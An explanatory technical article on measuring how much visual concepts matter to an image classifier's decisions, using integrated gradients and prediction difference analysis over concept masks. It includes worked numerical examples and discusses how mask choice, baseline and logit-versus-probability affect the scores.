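# Scoring the relevance of concepts in image classifiers with integrated gradients and prediction difference analysis, from single images to whole classes

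## What it means to score a concept's part in a classification

An image classifier is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list: "basketball", "police van", "golden retriever" and so on. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers in them are activations. In many networks the last step is a weighted sum. For an image $x$ and a class $k$ it reads

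$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, $w_k$ a list of weights that the network learned for the class, and $b_k$ a constant. The result $z_k$ is the logit, the classifier's raw score for the class, which may be any positive or negative number. A function known as softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

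A part of the picture can score differently depending on whether its effect is measured in logits or probabilities. If three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 2 to the top logit raises that class's probability from 0.87 to 0.98. If that logit had started at 1, with the other two unchanged, adding 2 would have raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.47. A class's probability can also fall while its own logit stays the same, because another class's logit has risen.

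An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of an input contributed to one output of a model. The part may be a pixel, a patch of the image or an activation in a hidden layer. The attribution is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), attribution methods usually present their scores as heatmaps laid over the image. These are also called saliency maps.

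### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows where in an image a model responds, but it may not show which features there matter. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a network that sorts portraits by age. The heatmap marks the region around the eyes for a child, a young adult and a person over sixty. When the researchers separated the contributions of individual hidden channels, they found large irises and round eyes behind the child's result, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows behind the young adult's, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs behind the oldest person's. In their picture of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, the heatmap marks the head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but a viewer cannot tell whether the colour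 or the shape mattered. Heatmaps of other birds also almost always mark the head or upper body. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, still give this limitation as their reason for building a new method.

A heatmap also describes only one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask the reader to imagine heatmaps of two cats, with brighter ears on one of them. The two maps don't show how important ears are to the class "cat" as a whole. Averaging maps pixel by pixel doesn't help, because a pixel that falls on an ear in one photograph may fall on a sofa in another. The viewer therefore has to look through many maps and form an impression.

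Kim and colleagues tested how accurate such impressions are. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to tell, approximately, whether each network relied on the object or on the words. Fifty crowd workers looked at heatmaps, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the object and the caption were. Workers ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. One of the two heatmap methods was integrated gradients (IG), which adds up gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel) along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The result is strong evidence against reading heatmaps by eye, but weaker evidence against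 the pixel scores themselves, because nobody in the experiment added up the scores over the object and over the caption and compared the totals.

### From a mask to a class score

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) do this kind of aggregation in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*. They argue that people have a limited capacity for condensing many heatmaps into one explanation and are prone to confirmation bias when they try, so they work with concepts instead. A concept is a recurring visual element or property that a person can name or that the model represents internally. Vielhaben and colleagues are more interested in what the model represents, and want to find structures that the network uses, whether or not these match human categories.

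Their procedure starts with a concept mask, the set of pixels assigned to a concept in one image. SSCCD obtains it from clusters of activations in a hidden layer. An attribution method then scores the masked region. With IG, every pixel $i$ has its own attribution $a_i$, and the score of concept $c$ is the sum over its mask $M_c$:

$$R_c(x) = \sum_{i \in M_c(x)} a_i(x).$$

Prediction difference analysis (PDA, or PredDiff in the paper) takes the masked region as one unit, a superpixel, fills it with plausible substitute values and measures how much the prediction changes. There are no pixel scores to add. Either way the result is a concept relevance, the score of one concept for one class in one image. The average over $N$ images is the class-wise concept importance:

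$$I_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_c(x_n).$$

Suppose the mask of a ball covers four pixels with attributions of 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.7. The ball's concept relevance is their sum, 2.0. If the ball scores 3.6 and 1.0 in two other images, its importance for "basketball" is the average of the three scores, 2.2.

Using a VGG16 network, Vielhaben and colleagues found five concepts for the police van class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their integrated gradients scores were 8.0 for livery, 7.8 for windows, 3.7 for tyres and underbody, 0.5 for street and 0.3 for buildings. The researchers chose these names after looking at the masks. Scores can also be negative. In a network that predicts the attribute "male" from portraits of celebrities, the chin scored 1.1 and the nose 1.0, while two background concepts scored −0.3 and −0.8.

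Earlier concept methods came with their own importance measures. Vielhaben and colleagues object that each of these measures works only within the method that introduced it, and that they rely on approximations of the original model. They say a concept method has three separate tasks, which are to find concepts, map them back into the image and quantify their relevance. If an established attribution method such as IG or PDA does the last task, a user can replace it while keeping the masks, or keep it and compare masks from different discovery methods. With a custom measure, one cannot tell whether a better result comes from better concepts or from a measure that scores them more favorably.

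This is a good argument for separating the jobs, but it does not make the attribution method right, since established methods also have known faults. A year later, the same three researchers took another route in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023). They split the activations $h(x)$ of the last hidden layer into one component per concept, plus a component for whatever the concepts do not cover, and multiplied each by the class weights $w_k$. The products and the constant $b_k$ add up to the logit, so no separate attribution method is necessary. This exact split works only if every operation after the chosen layer is linear, a restriction that does not apply to scoring a mask with IG or PDA.

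### Share, removal and sensitivity

Researchers use the word "importance" for at least three quantities: the share of the output that a method attributes to a region, the change in the output when the region is removed, and the sensitivity of the output to a concept. Sensitivity is how steeply the output rises as a hidden layer's activations move slightly in the direction that represents the concept.

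A concept's share of the logit, the effect of removing it, and the logit's sensitivity to it can differ widely without any of them being wrong. Suppose a network gives a logit of 6 whenever a picture contains police livery or emergency lights, and 0 when it contains neither. In a picture with livery alone, the livery's share is 6 and removing it lowers the logit by 6, but the sensitivity is 0 because a little more livery changes nothing. If the picture also contains lights, a method that divides the whole 6 and treats the two concepts alike credits each with 3, whereas covering the lights alone leaves the logit at 6, a change of 0.

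Summing integrated gradients (IG) scores over a concept's mask gives the concept's share of the relevance that IG distributes over the image, while prediction difference analysis (PDA) measures how much the prediction changes when the concept is removed. Other recent methods also take one of these approaches, and some papers use both. Elisha and colleagues weight a concept in a single image by the relative drop in probability when its region is set to zero, but for a whole class they add up relevance scores from another attribution method. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain difference in probability between the original and masked images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 0.25 under the relative measure and 0.2 under the plain one.

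Sensitivity has the longest history in concept work, through TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced. The user collects pictures of a concept, say stripes, and a set of random pictures; for one class, 30 pictures per concept were enough. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets by their activations in a hidden layer, and the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to its decision boundary is taken as the direction of "striped". For each zebra picture, the user computes the slope of the zebra logit along this direction, $S(x) = \nabla z_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v$, with the gradient taken in that layer. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. It ignores the size of the slope, and even the raw slope is a poor guide to contribution. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that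 the same steep slope may go with a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92. They trained a network to tell vertical from horizontal bars, with colour irrelevant to the answer, and TCAV still flagged colour as significant in two of three layers. They therefore combined TCAV with IG, accumulating the slope along a path from a baseline to the picture's actual activations and averaging the results over pictures. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, and the players' perceived gender and race 0.85 and 0.91. The combined method ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then floor and jersey. Its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those for random directions, though Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network unbiased. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness, the property that all attributions add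 up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline.

Tokas and colleagues measured how closely sensitivity and removal agree. They masked annotated concepts in photographs, ranked the concepts by the resulting drop in probability and compared this ranking with the one from TCAV. For three networks on celebrity portraits, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.32, 0.21 and 0.19. On everyday scenes it was between 0.03 and 0.12. These low correlations show that a ranking by sensitivity cannot replace a ranking by removal. Tokas and colleagues also count them against TCAV because they treat the masking result as the ground truth, but masking is one of the competing definitions and the one their own method uses.

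### Four decisions

To score concepts this way, the user must first choose a mask. In the police van experiment, a second network, a ResNet50, had a concept for emergency lights that the VGG16 lacked, and Vielhaben and colleagues took this as a hint that the two networks follow different strategies. Both analyses were limited to five concepts. In an appendix, the researchers allowed the VGG16 more than five, and the emergency lights appeared there too. Much of the difference between the networks may therefore come from how finely the user divides the masks.

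The next step is to choose the attribution method, which determines whether the score measures a concept's share of the output or the effect of removing the concept. This step also involves choosing whether to explain the logit or the probability, and what to substitute for absent information, which is a baseline image in integrated gradients (IG) and replacement pixel values in prediction difference analysis (PDA).

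The user must then decide how to combine scores within an image. A mask of 5,000 pixels with an average attribution of 0.001 has a sum of 5, and a mask of 500 pixels with an average of 0.008 has a sum of 4. The sum ranks the large region first, while the mean ranks the small one first, by a factor of eight. PDA doesn't require this choice for a single concept, but it does require one for two concepts together. The user can add the two scores or remove both regions at once. In the invented picture of a police van with livery and lights, adding the scores gives 0 and removing both regions gives 6.

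The last decision is which images to combine scores across, and how. SSCCD averages over pictures of the class. Tokas and colleagues average over the 50 pictures in a database that best match the concept, regardless of class, and divide the mean by the standard deviation, so that a concept with erratic scores ranks lower. It may also be worth keeping the image scores beside the class score. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label given pictures "zebra". They were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with class-wise scores, and 82% with both class-wise and image scores. No group saw the image scores alone, so the study doesn't show whether the class-wise scores added anything to them.

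## Drawing the concept masks

SSCCD takes its masks from the classifier itself. Its experiments use two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. These networks slide small filters across the image, so their hidden layers keep its layout on a coarser grid. For a 224×224-pixel image, VGG16's last convolutional layer has a 14×14 grid with 512 activations in each cell. Vielhaben and colleagues treat each cell's activations as a feature vector, so one image supplies 196 feature vectors, each reflecting what the network has detected around one place in the image.

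### From feature vectors to a mask

A concept in SSCCD is a linear subspace of the feature space, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. Earlier methods represented a concept as a single direction, or line. Vielhaben and colleagues consider this too narrow, because the same concept can look different from picture to picture. Basketball shirts, for example, come in many colours.

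To find the subspaces, they sample feature vectors $\phi_j$ from training images of the class and rewrite each one as a weighted sum of the others, with few non-zero weights $g_{ij}$:

$$\phi_j \approx \sum_{i \neq j} g_{ij}\,\phi_i.$$

A vector can be written as a weighted sum of others in the same subspace, so the weights mostly link members of the same group. For example, (3, 4, 0) is 3 times (1, 0, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1, 0), with no vector along the third axis needed. After discarding outliers, Vielhaben and colleagues cluster the vectors by the strength of these links, $|g_{ij}| + |g_{ji}|$. They then run principal component analysis on each cluster to find the directions along which its vectors vary most, and the main directions span the concept's subspace. The user can set the number of clusters or let a rule choose it. The rule gave only two for police vans, and the researchers set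 the number at five for most of their experiments.

In a new image, they measure how well the feature vector $\phi_{uv}$ in row $u$ and column $v$ of the grid fits the subspace $S_c$ of concept $c$. The measure is the principal angle, the smallest angle between the vector and any vector $a$ in the subspace:

$$\cos \theta_c(u,v) = \max_{a \in S_c} \frac{\phi_{uv} \cdot a}{\lVert \phi_{uv} \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert} = \frac{\lVert P_c\,\phi_{uv} \rVert}{\lVert \phi_{uv} \rVert}.$$

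Here $P_c\,\phi_{uv}$ is the projection of the vector onto the subspace. If the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the vector (3, 4, 1) has the projection (3, 4, 0) and makes an angle of 11.3° with it. For the vector (2, 1, 2), the angle is 41.8°. A smaller angle means that the cell expresses the concept more strongly. The angle doesn't depend on the vector's length, so a faint response can have the same angle as one ten times as large. For example, (30, 40, 10) also has an angle of 11.3°.

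The angles for all 196 cells form the concept map. Bilinear upsampling enlarges it to the size of the image by giving each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. To turn the enlarged map $\tilde{\theta}_c$ into a mask, SSCCD uses a threshold $\delta_c$, the median angle between the subspace and the training vectors in the concept's cluster:

$$M_c(x) = \{\, i : \tilde{\theta}_c(i) \le \delta_c \,\}.$$

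If a cluster had five members with angles of 6°, 9°, 12°, 18° and 25°, the threshold would be the median, 12°. Of the two vectors above, the first would fall inside the mask and the second outside. Using the median means the user doesn't have to set the threshold, but it is strict, since about half of the vectors that defined the concept have angles above it. Each concept has its own threshold, so masks can overlap and leave some pixels uncovered.

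With VGG16 and five clusters, the basketball class gave four usable concepts: shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym floor and wall. The fifth concept did not reach its threshold anywhere in the test set, and the researchers left it out. Its cluster may have depended on peculiarities of the training images. For comparison, they applied principal component analysis directly to the feature vectors, so each concept was a single direction. The resulting masks were less compact, differently coloured shirts needed separate concepts, and no concept represented the ball. The two methods set the threshold differently, which may explain some of the difference in compactness but is unlikely to explain why the ball was missing.

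A concept map shows where a concept is expressed, not how relevant it is to the class. In their later method, MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues draw a concept activation map for expression and a separate concept relevance map for the effect on the class. The gym wall can fill half of the activation map while contributing almost nothing to the relevance map.

### Masks from other sources

SSCCD needs no labels, but it requires access to the hidden layers and a new clustering for each class or set of classes. A person still has to name the resulting concepts, and in some cases there is nothing to name. For the ResNet50 and the class "trimaran", a sailing boat with three hulls, the researchers identified rigging, water and sky, but labelled two of the five concepts "empty/sky".

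A person can instead outline the concept by hand. This gives the region a name and a sharp border, but someone has to outline every picture, so researchers often rely on existing collections such as Pascal VOC, which has outlines for 20 kinds of object. An outline shows where people see a ball, but the classifier may have no matching representation. Researchers can test for one by training a linear classifier to recover the human outline from the feature vectors. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) did this for seven networks and more than 50 concepts in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They measured the fit as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that they cover together. The average was 0.23 in early layers and 0.45 in late ones, so even the masks recovered from late layers matched the human outlines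 only partly. When two masks of equal size have an IoU of 0.45, about 62% of each lies inside the other.

Superpixel algorithms need fewer resources. SLIC, a common one, needs neither labels nor training. It starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest to it in colour and position, recomputes the centres and repeats until they settle. The regions are unlabelled, so a person or another algorithm must decide which of them make up the ball. Vielhaben and colleagues also object that these algorithms draw regions without using the classifier, so a region may not match anything the classifier uses. They compared SSCCD with ACE, an earlier method that clusters superpixels, and found ACE's police van concepts fairly clear in training images but hard to recognise in new ones.

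In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) train a classifier to use superpixels. SLIC divides each image into about 100 of these regions, one network selects some of them, and a second classifies the image from the selected regions alone. On ten everyday classes, the selected regions covered about 40% of the image area, and accuracy was 89.5%, against 89.4% for a network given the whole image. They chose regions because masking single pixels hides little information. Accuracy was still 86.8% when they blacked out 60% of the pixels in an even pattern. Their method trains a new classifier and does not explain an existing one.

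General segmentation models, neural networks trained to outline objects of any kind, follow edges more closely than SLIC does. *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) combines the outlines from two versions of Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) and treats any uncovered area as one more segment. It then scores each segment by inserting it into a blank image and by deleting it from the original. An explanation took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 60.0 seconds for an earlier SAM-based method that estimated scores from many combinations of segments. The segments still have no names, and the classifier doesn't influence their borders.

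Text prompts let a segmenter produce masks that are already named. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", example images or both, and returns a mask for every matching object. Its training data contain 4 million different concept labels, including misleading ones that train it to return nothing when no object matches. Meta reports twice the accuracy of earlier systems on this task. A user could type "basketball" and "jersey" and get masks for thousands of images without drawing any. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) points out that mask quality then depends on how well the segmenter connects words with images. If it misinterprets a phrase, it produces a wrong mask with a clean border. Even a perfect mask of a jersey would show only which pixels the segmenter associates with the word.

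Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, build a classifier that uses text-prompted masks directly. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, picks the most likely concepts from a list. A second model, GroundingDINO, draws boxes around them, and SAM turns the boxes into masks. The classifier then computes each logit as a weighted sum over the masked segments. The masks are prepared once per image, which is acceptable for a fixed collection but can be too slow for live use. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that if the segmenter misses the object or merges it with the background, the error carries over to the classifier. The same masks would have no built-in connection to the decisions of an existing classifier.

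### How masks mislead

A mask from a hidden layer looks smooth because it is upsampled from a coarse grid, but upsampling adds no detail. In a 224×224 image, each cell of a 14×14 grid covers 16×16 pixels, or 256 in all. Each cell of a 7×7 grid, such as that of ResNet50's final block, covers 32×32 pixels, or 1,024. A ball 40 pixels across has an area of about 1,260 pixels, which is about five cells of the finer grid but little more than one of the coarser. If the outline is 8 pixels too far out all round, half a cell of the finer grid, the mask covers about 2,460 pixels. If it is 8 pixels too far in, the mask covers only about 450. Upsampling places the border by interpolating between the angles of neighbouring cells, so the border can move even if the edge of the ball doesn't. Suppose the threshold is 15° and one cell of the finer grid has an angle of 10°. If its neighbour has an angle of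 20°, the border falls midway between their centres, 8 pixels from the first cell's centre. If the neighbour has an angle of 40°, the border falls less than 3 pixels from that centre.

Vielhaben and colleagues compared police van concepts from the last two blocks of ResNet50. The earlier block gave separate concepts for the body, emergency lights and tyres. In the final block, one concept covered the whole upper part of the van, including windows, and some of the buildings behind it. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger factor by which the final block's masks are enlarged, and partly to the more abstract features of later layers.

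A feature vector also depends on an area of the image much larger than its own cell, called its receptive field. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, after thirteen convolutions and four pooling steps, the receptive field is 196×196 pixels, 150 times the area of a cell. A cell near the centre of the image can therefore respond to a ball partly because of the hands around it or the hoop above, and a mask drawn around the cell leaves these out. Marking the whole receptive field would be no better, since it would cover three quarters of the image. Vielhaben and colleagues chose upsampling because they think methods based on receptive fields often overestimate the area that matters. This is reasonable, as pixels at the edge of the field reach the cell through fewer connections than those in the middle, but the upsampled mask is still an approximation.

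Changing the threshold changes the area of the mask and therefore the score, even though the pixel attributions stay the same. Suppose six neighbouring cells have angles of 8°, 10°, 12°, 15°, 19° and 30°, and the pixel attributions in each cell add up to 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 respectively. Ignoring interpolation, a threshold of 12° gives a mask of 768 pixels and a concept relevance of 1.9. At 20° the mask has 1,280 pixels and the relevance is 2.0, and at 30° it has 1,536 pixels and the relevance falls to 1.6.

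Size can also make a region look important regardless of what it contains. Eisenberg and colleagues removed all segments but one from each of 3,000 bird images. Their classifier's prediction stayed the same in 90.5% of the images when they kept the segment it ranked highest, 84.8% when they kept the largest, and 68.2% when they kept a random one. Choosing by area alone therefore gave most of the improvement over a random choice. When comparing concepts, it helps to report the size of each mask beside its score.

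### Background inside the concept

A mask may also depend on a concept's background. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this with their linear classifiers, trained on human outlines in ordinary photographs. They cut out the objects, pasted them onto ten kinds of new backgrounds, such as roads, fields, forests and engine rooms, and measured how the IoU changed from its average over arbitrary backgrounds. The changes would be small if a concept's representation were independent of its surroundings.

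For boats, the IoU was 18.0% higher on fields and 37.9% lower in engine rooms. For aeroplanes, it was 11.3% higher and 26.9% lower. Engine rooms reduced the fit for nearly every concept, which Schwalbe and colleagues suggest may be due to their rich texture. If so, engine rooms are a hard background in general, and the drops there aren't evidence that a particular concept has come to include its usual background. The researchers find the results for roads more alarming, and their leading example is wild animals on roads, but the changes they report for these are small. In one of the two methods they tested, the IoU on roads fell by 0.9% for the red fox and 2.2% for the African elephant, and rose by 0.7% for the wild boar. The IoU for street signs fell by 9.7% on roads, where one would expect to find them. The study gives good evidence that concept masks change with the background, but weaker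 evidence that they fit best when the concept is in its familiar setting.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tested a remedy, training the linear classifiers on objects with randomly replaced backgrounds. One new background per image was enough to improve the masks on unfamiliar scenes, with little or no loss on the original photographs. If a concept still does badly on some background after this training, the cause may lie in the network's own features. The study used concepts that people define with examples and did not test SSCCD. SSCCD has some protection because background can form its own cluster, as the gym floor and wall did, but the ResNet50 concept that joined the van to the buildings behind it shows that this doesn't always happen.

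### One place, one score

Even a perfectly fitting mask can't separate properties that share the same pixels, such as the orange colour, pebbled texture and round outline of a basketball. Summing integrated gradients (IG) over the ball mixes the effects of all three, and prediction difference analysis (PDA) removes all three at once. If the masks for the concepts "orange" and "round" both covered the ball, the two concepts would receive the same score, even if the classifier ignored colour.

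Vielhaben and colleagues found such a case in the celebrity portraits. Their network had one nose concept for the attribute "male" and another for "female", both in the same part of the face. To see whether the features differed, they applied the male concept to both groups and divided the smallest angle in each portrait by the concept's threshold, so a value below 1 means the concept is active. The average was 0.99 for men and 1.05 for women. The male concept did pick out women's noses, but on average too weakly to count as active. The researchers conclude that the two concepts rest on different features, though both averages are close to the threshold. SSCCD can thus use subspaces to distinguish two concepts in the same location, but scoring the pixels loses this distinction once both concepts become masks over the same nose. Recovering it requires attribution to the hidden features, as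 when Achtibat and colleagues separated wrinkles from irises in the age classifier.

### Regions compared with scoring methods

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared the effect of these choices with that of the attribution method, varying each separately in over 300 combinations. They divided images into a 7×7 grid or about 49 SLIC regions, covered some of the regions with a uniform colour that faded towards the borders, and calculated each region's influence with five methods, including PDA. They then hid the pixels of 1,000 images step by step, once starting with the least influential and once with the most influential. With a good explanation, the prediction stays high in the first case and drops quickly in the second, so they measured quality as the difference between the two averages, in percentage points.

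For PDA, replacing the grid with SLIC raised this difference from 14.9 to 17.1. On the grid, the four methods tested under all conditions differed little, scoring between 14.6 and 15.8. Using the faded borders to score each pixel instead of each region raised PDA's result on the grid from 14.9 to 16.5. The type of smoothing made almost no difference, so the "smoothing" in the title refers to the per-pixel scores that faded borders make possible.

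The choice of which regions to cover together had the largest effect on the scores. When Pihlgren and Främling covered one region at a time, all five methods scored 13.3. When they used thousands of random combinations, PDA scored 25.6. They caution that a high score on this measure doesn't necessarily make an explanation more useful to people.

Later results are mixed. Hasić compared SLIC with Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm, on four networks. When he inserted regions in order of importance, Quickshift did better on all four, by 1.4 to 5.6 points, while switching between two scoring methods changed the result by at most 1.4 points. That small difference is less surprising because the two methods are closely related. When he deleted regions, Quickshift did better on two networks and slightly worse on the other two. Vandenhirtz and Vogt report that the choice of superpixel algorithm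 was unimportant in their system, but their classifier learned from masked images and could adapt to whatever regions it received. The classifiers in the other two studies were already fixed. An existing classifier is also fixed when concept masks are applied to it, so it is safer to assume that the masks' borders matter and to repeat the scoring with a second set of masks.

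## Summing integrated gradients over a mask

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline $x'$, for example an all-black image, to the picture $x$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, every pixel has covered the same fraction of its own distance. The score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

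where $f$ is the output that the user wants to explain and $i$ runs over single colour values, three per pixel in an ordinary colour picture. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to that value along the line. If a value rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the average slope is 3, its score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The slope at the picture itself takes less computation, but it can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. IG multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the distance of 2 and gets 1, the full change in the output. Image classifiers flatten out in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels,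 Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots an Inception V4 network's output for the correct class along the line, and the output rises early and then barely changes.

A computer approximates the integral by a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The score of a mask $M$ is, as before, the sum over its pixels, now including every colour channel: $R(M) = \sum_{i \in M} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. This sum requires the raw, signed scores, but published heatmaps often show processed ones. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, add up the three channels of each pixel, take the absolute value and cap it at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate the colours. This is sensible for display, but two pixels with scores of 0.4 and −0.4 would then add up to 0.8 instead of 0.

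### The pixel-level axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by axioms, properties they think any attribution method should have. One of these is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. IG satisfies it because of the chain rule. At each point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, the output's slope along the line is the sum of the input slopes, each multiplied by that input's total change from $x'$ to $x$. Integrating the output's slope along the line gives the total change in the output. The argument works for any baseline. It also works for any smooth path between the two images, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, although a different path may divide the same total differently among the pixels.

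Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a value if the picture and the baseline differ only in that value and produce different outputs. It also requires a score of zero for any value that never affects the output. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they compute that output differently. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. A user can therefore explain the gap between the logits for "police van" and "ambulance" by subtracting one set of scores from the other.

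Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. The symmetry axiom requires such inputs to get equal scores when their values are equal in the picture and equal in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line ensures this for every function. The axioms do not determine which baseline to use.

### Four inputs and two masks

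Suppose a classifier has four inputs and outputs $f = 2x_1 + x_2 x_3 - x_4$. All four inputs equal 1 in the image, so the output is 2. Mask A covers inputs 1 and 2, and mask B covers inputs 3 and 4.

If the baseline is 0 everywhere, each input equals $\alpha$ along the line. The slopes are 2, $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and −1, with averages of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Every input changes by 1, so these averages are also the scores. If the baseline is 0.5 everywhere, the slopes for inputs 2 and 3 run from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75. Each input now changes by 0.5, so these two inputs each score 0.375. The third row of the table uses a baseline of 0 for the first three inputs and 1 for the fourth.

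| Baseline | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mask A | Mask B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.5 | 1.375 | −0.125 | 1.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The output at the three baselines is 0, 0.75 and −1, so completeness holds each time. But B's score changes from −0.5 to −0.125 to 0.5, even though the classifier and the picture stay the same. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 also shrinks the scores unevenly, with A losing 45% of its score and B 75%. A correct total is therefore not evidence of a good baseline.

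The path matters as well, because the product $x_2 x_3$ belongs to both masks. The straight line splits it evenly. Suppose instead that, starting from 0, input 2 rises all the way to 1 before input 3 moves. While input 3 is still 0, raising input 2 has no effect, so input 2 gets 0 and input 3 gets 1. Mask A then scores 2 and mask B scores 0. In the opposite order, A scores 3 and B scores −1. The total is 2 in every case. (Removing a region treats such a product differently again.)

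### Logit or probability

Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, whereas Sarpong and Commey take $f$ to be the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues do not state which they used for SSCCD, but their police van scores of up to 8.0 suggest logits, since with probabilities the scores of a whole picture can add up to at most 1.

The choice affects any concept that supports a rival class. In *XRAI*, which introduced a method for adding IG scores over regions, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) explained the probability of "cat" for a picture of a cat and a dog. Both animals had positive and negative pixels, but the sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog. By their account, adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability from about 0 to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6.

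In a picture of a cat and a dog, the dog might score below 0 if the user explains the cat probability, but 0 if the user explains the cat logit. Suppose a classifier has only these two classes, and both logits are 0 at the baseline. Along the line from the baseline to the picture, the cat's pixels steadily raise only the cat logit, to 4, and the dog's pixels steadily raise only the dog logit, to 3.6. For the cat logit, the cat scores 4 and the dog 0. For the cat probability, which rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the cat scores 0.99 and the dog −0.89. The logit scores measure support for "cat", while the probability scores measure support for "cat" over "dog". The logit is the better default for ranking the concepts of one class, because other things in the picture change the scores only if they affect that logit. To compare the class with a particular rival, the user can explain the difference between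 their logits.

### Choosing a baseline

IG multiplies each slope by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel with exactly the baseline's colour scores zero, however much the classifier relies on it. In *XRAI*, a black baseline gave no attribution to the middle of a black beetle but gave some to bright background pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues had the same problem with the black parts of a killer whale. If a concept consists entirely of the baseline colour, its mask scores zero too.

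Integrated gradients also tends to give low scores to pixels close in colour to the baseline. Vielhaben and colleagues used the mean of the dataset as their baseline, which Sarpong and Commey say is a uniform grey image for ImageNet. Suppose this grey has a brightness of 0.45, a tarmac pixel 0.50 and a white pixel on the van's livery 0.95. If the average slope is 2 for both pixels, the tarmac pixel scores 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 and the livery pixel scores 2 × 0.50 = 1.0. The street's score of 0.5 in the police van experiment may be low because the network hardly uses the street, as Vielhaben and colleagues assume, or partly because tarmac is grey. Scoring the same masks with a second baseline would help to distinguish between these explanations.

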